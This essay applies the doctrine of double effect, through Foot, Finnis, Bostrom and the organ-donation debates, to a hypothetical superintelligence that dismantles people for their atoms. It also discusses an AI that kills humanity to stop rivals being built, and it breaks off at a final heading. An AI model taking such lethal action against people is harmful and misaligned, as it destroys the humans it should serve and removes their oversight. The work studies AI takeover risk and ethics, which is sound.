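# Whether a Superintelligence That Harvests Human Bodies for Matter Intends the Deaths It Causes

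## The scenario and the doctrine

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that outperforms human beings at practically every intellectual task. In one well-known scenario, such a machine harvests people, which means it takes their living bodies apart to use the matter in them. It bears them no ill will and gains nothing from their being dead, but the harvesting kills them. The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in moral philosophy, holds that a death an agent intends, as a goal or as a step towards one, is harder to justify than a death the agent only foresees. The machine intends to use the bodies, but whether it also intends the deaths is disputed.

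Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the scenario its best-known wording. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that can use molecular nanotechnology to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. The new arrangement kills everyone unless the AI takes living things into account when choosing it. He wrote that such an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his later book, calls the line "memetic", and Yudkowsky has kept using it. In a version to which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied, the machine is a paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Leaving a person alive then means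 giving up the paperclips that the person's atoms could have become.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), noting that human bodies contain useful resources, including nearby atoms, and that people depend on many other resources to stay alive. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, therefore counts humans among the resources on Earth that a superintelligence could take control of.

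Yudkowsky returned to the thought in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares. In a passage quoted in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, they deny that AIs will want to dominate people and say the trouble is that "we are made of atoms they could use for something else". Their online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, says a machine would not keep people for their labour or company because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If so, a machine would gain more from using the matter in people's bodies than from keeping them alive.

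### Matter, threats and by-products

People could die in this scenario in at least three ways, which discussions often fail to distinguish. One is harvesting, in which the machine uses the matter of human bodies as raw material or fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares explains why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone by pointing to the energy stored in the biosphere, which animals already tap when they eat.

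He also gives a separate reason. People who built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first. A machine that kills them for this reason wants them out of the way, whether or not it also wants their atoms.

Other deaths are by-products of the AI's activity. In the 2025 book's story about an AI called Sable, as retold by The Spectator, crops fail because solar cells darken the sky, and the oceans boil as the planet heats. People die because they cannot live on what remains, and their bodies are not used as material. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had given a similar warning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", that an AI may have other uses for the resources people need to survive.

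Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI cares nothing for people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The phrase suits deaths from the boiling oceans, but it fits harvesting less well, because there the AI uses people themselves as resources, as the atoms remark describes. Whether the phrase is accurate for harvesting depends on what a side effect is.

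### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine descends from Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. One act, Aquinas argued, may have two effects of which the agent intends only one: a man who strikes down an attacker may intend to save his own life, while the attacker's death lies outside his intention. Later theologians turned the idea into a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces the version that the Jesuit Joseph Mangan published in 1949, on which a person may perform an action with a good and a bad effect only if four conditions hold together:

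1. Considered in itself, the action is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Philosophers call the last of these the proportionality condition, which requires the good to be large enough to justify the harm. According to Peter Cataldo, Catholic moralists also consider how certain the harm is and how much it depends on the act. Both factors weigh as heavily as possible against harvesting, since the deaths are certain and depend entirely on it.

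The second and third conditions rely on the distinction between ends, means and side effects. An end is what an agent ultimately wants to achieve, and a means is anything the agent brings about because it helps to achieve that end. Philippa Foot (1967) explains in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that an agent intends both in the strict sense. A side effect is a result that the agent foresees but seeks neither as an end nor as a means. Jeremy Bentham called an agent's relation to such results oblique intention, in contrast to the direct intention of ends and means. Lawyers still use the term when an agent foresees a result as certain or nearly so.

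The standard illustration compares two wartime pilots who both want their side to win. The terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve, so the deaths are his means. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Their deaths are a side effect that does not advance his plan, and he intends them only obliquely. Even if both raids kill the same number of people and both pilots are equally sure of this beforehand, defenders of the doctrine hold that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly.

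The supposition about certainty matters here because a superintelligence might predict every death its project will cause. Under the doctrine, accurate prediction would not make any of those deaths a means. Hatred is no better as a test of whether a death is a means. The terror bomber may pity the people he bombs, and Foot observes that an agent can regret a means and still want it for the sake of the end. So when Yudkowsky remarks that the AI does not hate you, he rules out that the machine wants your death for its own sake, but leaves open whether your death is among its means.

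Deaths from waste heat look like the civilian deaths in the tactical raid. Killing people to stop them from building a rival machine looks more like terror bombing, since the machine benefits from getting rid of them. Harvesting resembles both raids in part. The machine acts on people to achieve its goal and needs them, or at least their bodies, to do so, but it has no evident use for their being dead. A defender of the machine could therefore call the deaths a side effect, but would have to address the closeness problem, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely tied to what an agent strictly intends that it counts as intended too. The defender must also answer Warren Quinn, who argued that deliberately involving people in a harmful plan is hard to justify even when the harm itself is no part of the agent's purpose.

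### Trivial ends and good ends

Whether a paperclip maximizer intends the deaths it causes makes little difference to whether they are permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine is commonly misread as permitting any harm that the agent merely foresees. Foot counters this misreading with a case that she says really happened, in which merchants killed a number of innocent people by selling cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers, short of work, who pass on the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers directly intend the deaths, while the merchants could truthfully say that nobody's death was part of their plan. Both groups are murderers in morality and in law, and Foot adds that a supporter of the doctrine need not find the merchants any less wicked. Earning a living could not justify those deaths,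 whether the seller intends them or only foresees them.

The paperclip maximizer's actions are impermissible under the doctrine whether the deaths are a side effect of its work or a means. If they are only a side effect, it is in the merchants' position and fails the proportionality condition, because no quantity of paperclips is a grave enough reason to cause them. If they are a means, it fails the second and third conditions as well.

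The position changes if the AI's end is good, as in an example from Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, he considers an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right, and asks what would happen if the correct moral theory were hedonistic consequentialism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. The AI would convert all the matter within its reach into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure, a hypothetical material that Bostrom calls hedonium. Human brains are not the most efficient arrangement, so the AI would probably convert them too. It would then be killing everyone for the sake of something that might have enormous value.

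Bostrom's supposition needs one change before the doctrine can apply to it. Consequentialism of this sort gives no moral weight to the difference between means and side effects, so if it were true, the doctrine would be false. The revised case keeps the value of the outcome but leaves open whether only the value of outcomes matters morally.

Under these conditions, whether the deaths are a means or a side effect can decide whether the doctrine permits them. If the good is great enough, deaths that are a side effect may pass the proportionality condition, but the same deaths as a means violate the third condition. The traditional Catholic version prohibits such deaths absolutely, however great the good. Secular versions are usually less strict. They require a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect, and a critic could reply that a universe full of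 pleasure would justify either. The question of intention therefore matters most to someone who accepts the absolute prohibition or a demanding secular version of the doctrine.

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this bias with an agent who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many people will be inclined to say that this agent intends the workman's death, and that an agent who diverts the trolley in the same way to save five lives does not. Yet the death contributes no more to the first plan than to the second. The paperclip maximizer and the maker of hedonium could likewise follow the same plan until the last step, when the atoms become either paperclips or hedonium. If the paperclip maximizer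 intends the deaths, so does the maker of hedonium. A reader who is sure that the first intends them but doubts that the second does is probably judging their ends rather than their intentions.

Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents, however good their end, to minimise the harm they foresee and to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, writing about war, argued that agents must accept additional risks or give up some of the benefit to do so. This is a serious demand on harvesting, because human bodies contain so little matter. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 billion kilograms, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass. Sparing them would take more resources than that, since they also need land, air and a tolerable temperature, but the sacrifice could still be small. Bostrom notes that an AI that set aside the whole Milky Way for humanity would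 still have around a hundred billion galaxies to turn into hedonium. A planner that had this option and harvested people anyway would fail the requirement to minimise harm, whatever it intended. The dispute about intention is therefore decisive only if sparing people is impossible, or if the loss is too large to accept in absolute terms despite being a tiny fraction of the whole, which is not far-fetched when the whole is billions of galaxies.

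Foot herself came to doubt that intention explains why such killings are wrong. In one of her examples, which is close to harvesting, doctors could save several dangerously ill people, but only by killing someone and making a serum from the body. The doctrine condemns the doctors because they aim at an innocent person's death. Foot came to prefer another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, and the doctors would be injuring one person to help others. Her principle counts against harvesting for a good end even if the deaths are a side effect, and it seems to count equally against boiling the oceans for a good end. Finding that the machine does not intend the deaths would therefore remove one ground for condemning it, but not this one.

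Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a good end would excuse the killing, though they don't appeal to either principle. In an answer on their book's website, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision of the future "sounds like supervillain behavior". They also doubt that a superintelligence would be conscious in the ways that matter. They expect a future closer to the paperclips than to Bostrom's hedonium, so on their account the killing would usually fail the proportionality condition, whether or not the deaths were intended.

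Mangan, Foot and Quinn wrote about human agents. The only machines the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers are self-driving cars, in its discussion of the trolley cases. It asks what rules people should program into the cars and does not discuss the cars' own intentions. Applying the doctrine to a superintelligence that harvests people is largely an extension of these arguments beyond the cases they were made for. It assumes that a machine can have ends and means in the sense that the two pilots do, and that assumption needs its own defence.

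## What the plan needs: the atoms or the deaths

Suppose that the machine does have ends and means, as the two pilots do. Someone who denies that it intends the deaths can point to its plan, which has three steps: the machine gets hold of human bodies, dismantles them, and uses their matter for construction. We can identify its means by asking what makes each step work.

The plan is to acquire bodies, dismantle them and build with their atoms, and none of these steps requires anyone to be dead. A body is worth acquiring because it is within reach and contains carbon, hydrogen and other useful elements, which is as true of a living person as of a corpse. Dismantling it frees those elements by breaking the structures that hold them in place. The person dies at some point during this, perhaps in the first second, but the process would free just as much matter if the person somehow survived.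 Construction then uses the atoms, and a carbon atom behaves the same whether or not the person it came from is alive.

The machine would gain nothing from the deaths alone. If everyone died overnight and the bodies vanished, it would still be short of material. It could process a planet covered in fresh corpses the same way, without killing anyone.

This argument relies on the strict reading of intention, the view that an agent intends only the parts of a plan that help achieve its goal, and only under the descriptions that explain how they help. "Taking the body apart" explains how the machine gets the matter, while "killing the person" is a true description of the same operation but doesn't explain this. On the strict reading, the machine therefore intends to take people apart but does not intend to kill them.

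### The survival test

Two examples from Foot suggest a way to check this result. The driver of a runaway tram can steer only onto a track where five men are working or a track with one man on it, and he steers towards the one. A judge faces rioters who will take bloody revenge on part of the community unless someone is punished for a crime. He cannot find the culprit, so he can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each trades one life for five. But if the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and the tram misses him, the driver does not get down and kill him, whereas the judge has to make sure his victim dies some other way if hanging him proves difficult.

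The survival test generalises the contrast by asking whether the agent would still have reason to bring about the death if the victim somehow survived what the agent did. The judge would still have reason to, but the driver would not. Applying the test to harvesting means imagining a person who survives the loss of her whole body, perhaps because a computer goes on running a copy of her mind. The machine would already have her atoms, so it would have no reason to kill her. It might want the computer's atoms as well, but her death would still not be its aim.

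A person might also survive by hiding with her body intact, and the machine would then go looking for her. This differs from the tram case, where the driver has no further interest in a man who has got clear of the track, because the machine is after people's bodies. It is still not after their deaths, because its search would end when it had the matter, and if she died in a fall while running away, it would come and collect the body. The test therefore has to keep the harvest fixed and change only whether the victim dies. Otherwise even the tactical bomber would fail it. If he heard that everyone near the arms factory was alive, he would suspect that his bombs had missed and have reason to fly back.

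Foot did not think her contrast vindicated the doctrine. She observed that the man on the track usually has some chance of escape, whereas choosing to execute someone makes his death certain, so the difference between the cases might be one of probability. She wanted to know whether aiming at a death matters when both deaths are equally certain. Harvesting raises this question because its victims are certain to die whether or not the superintelligence aims at their deaths.

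Passing the survival test is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, the Catholic philosophers Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001) call an agent's readiness to stop a sign of what the agent intends, but not a criterion for it. They were answering the theologian Jean Porter (1996), who imagined a doctor trying to end a patient's suffering by killing him. The attempt fails to kill him but happens to relieve his suffering, so the doctor stops. She passes the test, yet she plainly intended his death when she made the attempt. The philosopher Adam Omelianchuk, writing about organ donors, objects to counterfactual tests in general, although formal definitions of machine intention include versions of this one.

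The doctor originally planned to relieve the suffering by means of the death, and luck then made the death unnecessary. The harvester never planned to use the deaths as a means, so the doctor's case does not show that the harvester intends them. It does show that the structure of a plan determines whether a death is intended, and that the test is only a rough way of identifying that structure.

### Craniotomy

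The strict reading took shape in a dispute about craniotomy, an operation performed during labour. When a baby's head was too large to pass through the birth canal, mother and child could both die. A surgeon could save the mother by crushing the baby's skull, sometimes after emptying it, and then removing the body. Catholic moralists who used the doctrine of double effect condemned this as direct killing. They allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the fetus would die just as surely.

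The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that they were misapplying their own distinction. As Foot reports his argument, the child's death does not strictly help to save the mother, so anyone who distinguishes means from foreseen consequences should count it as an unwanted consequence. Foot thought this was a reasonable reading of the doctrine's wording, but one that "would make nonsense of it from the beginning". She wrote that an agent may want an event under one description and not under another, but that this does not make it two events, one inside the agent's aim and one outside it.

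Finnis and colleagues accept the conclusion that Hart offered as a criticism. On their account, an agent deliberates by forming proposals and intends everything in the proposal they adopt. A farmer who castrates calves to make them fat and docile knows that this sterilises them. If their sterility is of no use to him, and he would even have liked to keep a few for breeding, then he does not intend to sterilise them, although anyone watching would say that he was doing so.

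Another of their examples bears on Foot's point about events. A woman with an uncontrollable stutter decides to testify at her brother's trial. She knows she will stutter, and the stuttering is part of her speech rather than a result of it. She does not intend to stutter, and it even hinders her purpose by distracting the jury. So an agent can intend one feature of a performance and merely accept another, while knowing about both. If that is right, the fact that taking a person apart and killing her are one event does not by itself show that the harvester intends her death.

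Grisez argued in an earlier book that the surgeon can propose simply to change the child's physical dimensions and remove the child. He noted that the procedure would be exactly the same if the child had already died. Harvesting would also be the same if the humans were already dead, as the planet of corpses illustrates.

Porter replied that the killing is a separate stage of the operation. If the surgeon walked away after crushing the skull, the mother would almost certainly die, so the crushing does not by itself save anyone. Finnis and colleagues concede this but deny that it matters. They argue that changing the shape of the skull is the means to the later steps, that the death is a side effect of that means, and that "no side effect of a means is part of the means". The harvester could give the same answer, since its victims die before it builds anything from their matter.

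They also think the older manuals of moral theology were wrong to treat every cause of the good effect as a means to it. Their counterexample is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. His comrades live because his body absorbs the fragments as the explosion destroys it. The destruction of his body comes before the good effect and helps to cause it, but few people would say he chose it as his means. He chose to use his body as a shield. By the same reasoning, the machine could use a body as raw material without choosing the death as a means, even if the death always came first.

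Not all of their fellow Catholics accept this. In 1884 and 1889 the Holy Office, the Vatican body responsible for doctrine, ruled that Catholic institutions could not safely teach that craniotomy is permissible. Finnis and colleagues read the rulings as pastoral caution, not as a finding that the operation is wrong. According to *Magisterial teaching on vital conflicts*, a reply to one of their critics, the Church has in practice tolerated debate on the question among faithful scholars for the last forty years.

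### The bomber who needs only seeming deaths

Craniotomy is an unusual case, and a defender of the doctrine could concede it without losing much. Jonathan Bennett applied the strict reading to the terror bomber, a case the doctrine had seemed to settle. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) recounts his argument that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they then miraculously came back to life, his strategy would have worked just as well. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives a more realistic version, in which the civilians hide in deep shelters and their government, believing them dead, gives the bomber everything he wanted by surrendering.

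The argument also applies to Foot's judge, who strictly needs a convincing execution, although Foot says he needs the man's death. He wants the rioters to go home, and they will if they believe they have seen the culprit hanged. If the man revived afterwards and the judge could smuggle him abroad, the judge would have no reason to hang him again.

Alexander Pruss argues in *Plans and their Accomplishment* that the bomber intends the civilians' deaths, because the way he has chosen to make them seem dead is to make them dead. Pruss adds that this argument will not deal with more sophisticated cases, and it does not seem to deal with harvesting. The harvester has a stronger defence than the bomber on this point because it does not obtain atoms by killing people. The dismantling yields the atoms and the deaths separately.

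Pruss's answer also separates two versions of the strict reading. McMahan describes a "narrow conception of an intended means", on which an agent may intend only what he or she believes is minimally necessary for the end. Finnis and colleagues look at what the agent chose. They describe a spy who decides, with great regret, to kill a house guest who has discovered his treason. He pushes her off a cliff and checks that she is dead. He needs only her silence, so on the narrow conception he could claim to intend nothing more. Finnis and colleagues maintain that he intends to kill her, because killing her is the method he chose.

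The two versions can disagree about a machine too. If people struggle, the machine might kill them before taking them apart, to keep them still. An anaesthetic would work as well, so on the narrow conception the machine intends only their stillness. If it has chosen killing as its way of keeping them still, Finnis and colleagues would have to say that it intends their deaths. On either version, a machine that simply dismantles living people does not intend their deaths.

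The strict reading deserves to be taken seriously because it gives a plausible answer in some ordinary cases. In an example of McMahan's, a person under a potentially lethal attack can defend herself only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. She knows that this will kill the attacker, but McMahan finds it quite plausible that she intends only to incapacitate him. One reply to Bennett is that killing the civilians is too close to making them seem dead for the bomber to intend one without the other. Anyone who gives this reply may have to say that the defender also intends to kill, which followers of Aquinas have wanted to deny.

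### The man in the cave

Foot gave the best-known reason for rejecting the strict reading. In her example, a party of cavers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They must either blast him out with a stick of dynamite or drown. In one version his head is inside the cave and he will drown too, while in another his head is outside and rescuers will eventually reach him. Foot imagines the cavers pleading that they merely foresaw his death and wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". She calls a version of the doctrine that accepts this plea ridiculous.

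The harvester makes the same kind of excuse as the cavers. It intends to reduce a person to small pieces and describes the death as a side effect. If anything, the cavers have the stronger excuse, because they only need the man out of the way and would gladly move him in one piece if they could. The harvester needs the pieces, so it intends the destruction of the body even on the strict reading.

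If the excuse works here, it works almost everywhere. McMahan observes that agents very rarely strictly need a person to be killed to achieve what they want. The gravediggers who hand out poisoned oil need only funerals. An heir who murders a rich uncle needs only for the relevant people to believe that the uncle is dead. A superintelligence that wipes out humanity to prevent a rival machine needs only for people to be unable to build one, and permanent paralysis would achieve that. On the narrow conception, then, almost the only killers who clearly intend a death are those who want it for its own sake. The deaths are a side effect whether the machine kills people because they are a threat or harvests them for matter, so the difference between these motives no longer matters much under the doctrine.

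In *What have I done?*, Chappell (2013) adds to the list an abortionist who is only clearing an obstacle from the womb, a bomber over Nagasaki who is only pressing a button to end the war, and a concentration camp guard who is only mixing chemicals to keep his job. If all of them can use the excuse, only the doctrine's proportionality condition still limits what people may do, which would concede the argument to consequentialists. Chappell once defended a very strict reading but gives it up in this paper. The paper quotes Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared such excuses to saying that one is merely moving a knife through a region of space when a human neck is there.

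Part of this criticism is unfair to Finnis and colleagues. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, traces it to Pascal, who accused the Jesuits of permitting almost any act by letting the agent redirect his intention. Finnis and colleagues do not think that agents can choose their intentions by choosing their words. A man who uses an attack as his chance to kill an old enemy intends to kill him, even if his conduct looks like self-defence and he tells the court that it was. His intention depends on how he actually deliberated, and he can lie about that or deceive himself.

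This answers Pascal, but a perfectly honest planner poses another difficulty. Human killers usually think of what they are doing as killing. A machine might plan entirely in terms of the positions of atoms, with no step that mentions a person or a death. By the standard of Finnis and colleagues, it would then intend no killing, because it had never thought of its victims as anything but matter. A human murderer who recognised his victim as a person would be guilty of intending a death, while the machine would not, and many people will find that result harder to accept than the cavers' plea.

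A critic who ridicules the strict reading has not shown where it goes wrong, however. Foot admitted that defenders of the doctrine would have considerable difficulty with the closeness problem, and philosophers have since proposed several criteria of closeness. Until one of them works, the critic has no principle to explain their strong conviction about the cave.

### Unintended killings that are still wrong

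Fischer and colleagues open their article with a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. Strict readers can agree with it, just as a supporter of the doctrine can condemn Foot's oil merchants. Finnis and colleagues discuss a man who plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on the aircraft itself. The passengers' deaths are not part of his proposal, so he does not intend them, but his willingness to cause them is still gravely wrong.

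They also do not rank every unintended killing below every intended one. In another of their cases, a hospital doctor knows that a patient will die unless she gets her medicine by midnight, but he goes out to close a profitable business deal instead. They suggest that this may be a graver sin than when a shopkeeper kills a mobster who is extorting money from her. A surgeon also commits a serious wrong by removing a cancerous womb early when waiting a few weeks would have saved the baby at little extra risk to the mother. They are willing to call this homicide because it is unjust to the baby, but they deny that the surgeon intends the death.

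The reply makes the strict reading less shocking, but it also changes the possible objections to harvesting people for a good end. If the deaths are unintended, the absolute Catholic prohibition on intentional killing does not forbid turning people into hedonium, and the objection has to be that the machine treats its victims unjustly. Finnis and colleagues say that fairness to both mother and baby should decide whether a surgeon may perform a craniotomy. In that case the child is expected to die whatever the surgeon does, whereas the people the machine takes apart would otherwise have gone on living.

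## Taking vital organs from living donors

Removing a living person's heart for transplant is the nearest human counterpart to harvesting bodies for matter. The surgeon wants part of the donor's body as material for someone else, whereas a surgeon who performs a craniotomy has no use for the child's body. Hospitals do not perform this operation, but philosophers and theologians have argued at length about whether the surgeon would intend the donor's death. Most of their arguments also apply to the superintelligence.

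Foot discusses two early versions of this case and contrasts them with one in which a drug is in short supply. One patient needs the whole stock to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each, and most people agree that the doctors should save the five and let the one die. Foot then asks why doctors may not kill one person to get spare parts to graft on to people who need them, or to make a serum from the dead body. According to the doctrine, the difference is that "we aim at the death of an innocent man" only in these last two cases.

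Foot treats killing someone for a serum and killing someone for spare parts alike, but on the strict reading the death may be a means only in the serum case. If only a dead body will yield the serum, the doctors need the person to be dead, so the death is one of their means. The death is also a means in Foot's example of people who let a beggar starve because they want bodies for medical research. But a heart from a living donor works at least as well as one from a corpse, so a doctor who collects spare parts needs the heart, not the death. Harvesting resembles the spare-parts case because the machine can take matter from living bodies.

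### A surgeon who would rather the donor lived

The dead donor rule forbids surgeons to remove vital organs from living people. It applies the general prohibition on killing the innocent to transplants, and doctors normally declare a donor dead before the operation starts. If a surgeon could remove a living donor's heart without intending to kill, the doctrine of double effect might permit an operation that the rule forbids. In *Can Double-Effect Reasoning Justify Lethal Organ Donation?*, Omelianchuk finds versions of this argument in writers who otherwise disagree about ethics. Torbjörn Tännsjö is a utilitarian, Bronner is a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best results), and Charles Camosy and Joseph Vukov work within Catholic moral theology.

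Tännsjö imagines a doctor who cuts up an unsuspecting patient, gives the organs to people who would otherwise die, and is never found out. He argues that anyone who believes in the sanctity of life and the doctrine of double effect, but not in Kant's principle against using people merely as means, must accept what the doctor does, because the doctor wants only the organs and would take them without killing the patient if he could. Tännsjö concludes that the doctrine cannot explain what is wrong here, so its supporters need a separate rule against the wrongful use of another person.

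Bronner (2019), in *Lethal Organ Donation*, considers only whether a surgeon who takes vital organs from a willing donor intends the donor's death. He applies a version of the survival test. If the surgeon came to believe that the donor might live, perhaps on dialysis or by a miracle, the surgeon would not change the procedure to ensure the donor's death, for instance by removing extra organs that nobody could use.

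Many organ donors are patients whom doctors count as dead because their brains have stopped working, but some critics suspect that these patients are still alive. In *Double Effect Donation*, Camosy and Vukov (2021) argue that such patients may donate their vital organs even if they are alive, because the donation aims at saving other people and not at the donor's death. They accept that a healthy person could then donate in the same way, and call this implication a "bitter pill".

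Camosy and Vukov's main example adapts the film *John Q.* A father gives his heart to his son. While a machine keeps the father alive by circulating and oxygenating his blood, a second heart unexpectedly becomes available. The surgeon gives it to him, and both father and son live. Camosy and Vukov conclude that removing a vital organ "does not of its very nature aim at death".

Surgeons already remove hearts from some living donors without killing them. In one kind of domino transplant, a patient with diseased lungs and a sound heart receives a new heart and lungs together, and the surgeons give the patient's old heart to someone else. A donor whose heart is removed dies from being left without a heart or a substitute for one.

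Another of Bronner's arguments does not depend on anyone surviving. It uses an example from Finnis and colleagues, in which a soldier throws himself on a grenade. Bronner says that a donor can intend surgeons to extract her organs without intending to die, just as the soldier can intend his body to absorb the blast without intending to die. If the donor need not intend her death, the surgeon need not intend it either, because he is extracting the organs for the same purpose. He cuts into the donor to get the organs and wants the organs to save the recipients, and her death plays no part in this plan.

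The philosopher Christopher Tollefsen has suggested a similar defence for surgeons who take organs from patients soon after their hearts stop. If these patients are still dying, the surgeons may only be hastening death as a side effect. A contributor to Public Discourse replied that taking the heart and lungs out of a living patient does more than hasten death.

### What an imagined survivor can show

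Omelianchuk does not think the father's second heart tells us much about a surgeon who has no second heart to give. Counterfactual tests can help clarify agents' intentions by showing what they would do if their plans misfired and how they would feel about a harm if they could avoid it. But the surgeon has to act in the actual world, where the death is unavoidable, and he cannot plan on a miracle. So the test does not show that he avoids willing the death as a means.

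Omelianchuk compares the surgeon to a traveller who buys a ticket to Berlin and then, by some miracle, gets the money back. The refund does not spoil the traveller's plan, because spending money was never the goal, but it was still part of the means of getting to Berlin. Similarly, the surgeon's plan would still succeed if the donor survived. This proves that the death was not the surgeon's goal, but it could still have been part of his means. Omelianchuk thinks that people who rely on these tests often confuse what an agent intends with what the agent values.

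This is a good objection to the survival test, because the traveller passes it despite plainly intending to pay, just as the doctor in Porter's example passed it despite trying to kill his patient. But the comparison does not show that the surgeon intends the donor's death. The airline issues a ticket because the traveller pays for it, whereas the donor's death does not explain how the recipient gets a heart. A defender of the surgeon can therefore give up the test and rely on the structure of the plan, as a defender of the harvester can.

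Omelianchuk next objects to the strict reading itself. He distinguishes the proposal an agent adopts from the action the agent performs. The surgeon may think of himself only as removing organs, but anyone watching can see that these organs are keeping the donor alive. If the surgeon did not know this, we could say he did not intend to kill. Since he does know it, Omelianchuk argues, he cannot leave lethality out of the description of his action just because that description does not serve his purposes. An account of intention should draw on what observers can see as well as on how the agent deliberates.

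For the observer's side of this account, Omelianchuk turns to Chappell, who thinks that actions have public meanings much as words do, so agents cannot make a beheading count as whatever they like. Chappell calls the shared understandings behind these meanings "pragmatic conventions". In surgery, according to Omelianchuk, they draw on the instruments, the nature of the body, the duty to do no harm and the law of homicide. He thinks they give us strong reason to believe that nobody could intend to remove a person's heart, lungs, liver and kidneys, with no plan to replace them, without intending the operation to be lethal. He also thinks that to behead someone, blow them up or incinerate them is to intend their death. The same is presumably true of dismantling a person for her carbon.

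Such conventions are a reliable guide to what strangers intend, because people who behead someone nearly always want that person dead. But they may not settle a case in which we already know the agent's reasons. Omelianchuk makes an exception for extraordinary evidence from the agent's own perspective, and he says we often lack the conventions to understand what people intend with new technology. A superintelligence that took people apart with molecular machinery might be an exception on both counts, since its plans could be unusually explicit and humans would have no experience of such a practice. His argument therefore gives people a stronger reason to call harvesting killing than to think the machine's plan includes the deaths.

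He exposes a difficulty for Camosy and Vukov. They maintain that death is part of a craniotomy, whatever the surgeon intends, but not part of removing a healthy person's vital organs. If removing a heart is separate from the death because the person could receive a second heart, then a craniotomy should be separate from the death too, because a miracle could repair the skull. They could answer that machines can replace a heart while nothing comparable exists for a crushed skull, but then the nature of the act would depend on medical technology. Bronner is more consistent, since he told Omelianchuk that his own view of intention would also allow a craniotomy.

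### The soldier and the donor

Omelianchuk argues that the grenade example differs from donation because a shield can serve its purpose, keeping harm from reaching people, without being damaged. If the grenade fails to explode, the soldier has still done what he set out to do. He accepts that the blast may injure him, but he does not need it to. A donor whose operation is cancelled, however, has not donated anything. The recipient can get the organ only if a surgeon cuts it out, so the donor has to choose the injury as a means.

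Harvesting, like organ donation, cannot leave the body intact, because the machine needs the body's matter. This comparison strengthens the claim that the machine intends an injury, but it does not show that the machine intends a death.

Omelianchuk thinks the injury is enough to condemn the surgeon. Even the father who receives a second heart has suffered a grave wound that didn't benefit his own body, and doctors may wound patients only to heal, relieve or comfort them. But a surgeon who takes a kidney from a healthy volunteer also wounds one person to help another, and nearly everyone accepts that operation. Anyone who objects to lethal donation has to explain why taking a heart is different. Pointing out that the donor dies isn't enough, because the surgeon's defenders already admit that.

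Wesley J. Smith, a critic of modern bioethics, makes a different objection to the comparison in National Review's *Bioethicist* (2025). Smith points out that the soldier jumps on the grenade himself, while a surgeon who kills for organs is more like the other soldiers throwing him onto it. This is even truer of the harvester, whose victims have not volunteered. But the soldiers who throw their comrade want his body between them and the explosion, and his death is no more useful to them than it would have been to him if he had jumped. Their act is terrible even if his death is a side effect. Smith also argues that "there can be only one outcome" when a surgeon takes a living person's liver, and that everyone involved would know it. Under the doctrine, however, knowing that a death is certain is not the same as intending it.

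Omelianchuk also denies that lethal donation meets the proportionality condition, even if the donor consents and the surgeon does not intend the death. Weighing the donor's life against the recipients' lives assumes that one life can be traded for others, which many opponents of consequentialism reject. He compares the practice to letting people sell themselves into slavery. A law that allowed this out of respect for free choice would destroy the freedom it was meant to respect, and killing donors to protect life would similarly undermine life as a good that doctors ought to protect. Omelianchuk's *The Inviolateness of Life and Equal Protection* adds that lethal harvesting treats the organs as worth more than the donor. In his view, people are equal because each has a dignity that comes from having a rational nature and does not vary with quality of life.

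Some of his worries are specific to hospitals. If only the sick and dying could donate vital organs while alive, they might feel that they had to justify staying alive. If anyone could, doctors would need safeguards against accepting donors who were pressured or mentally ill, and people on the waiting list would die during every delay. Taking a healthy person's heart also creates a new patient who needs one. The objection about worth also applies to a machine that breaks people down for their elements, because it treats those elements as more valuable than the people, whether or not it intends their deaths.

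### A living body treated as a corpse

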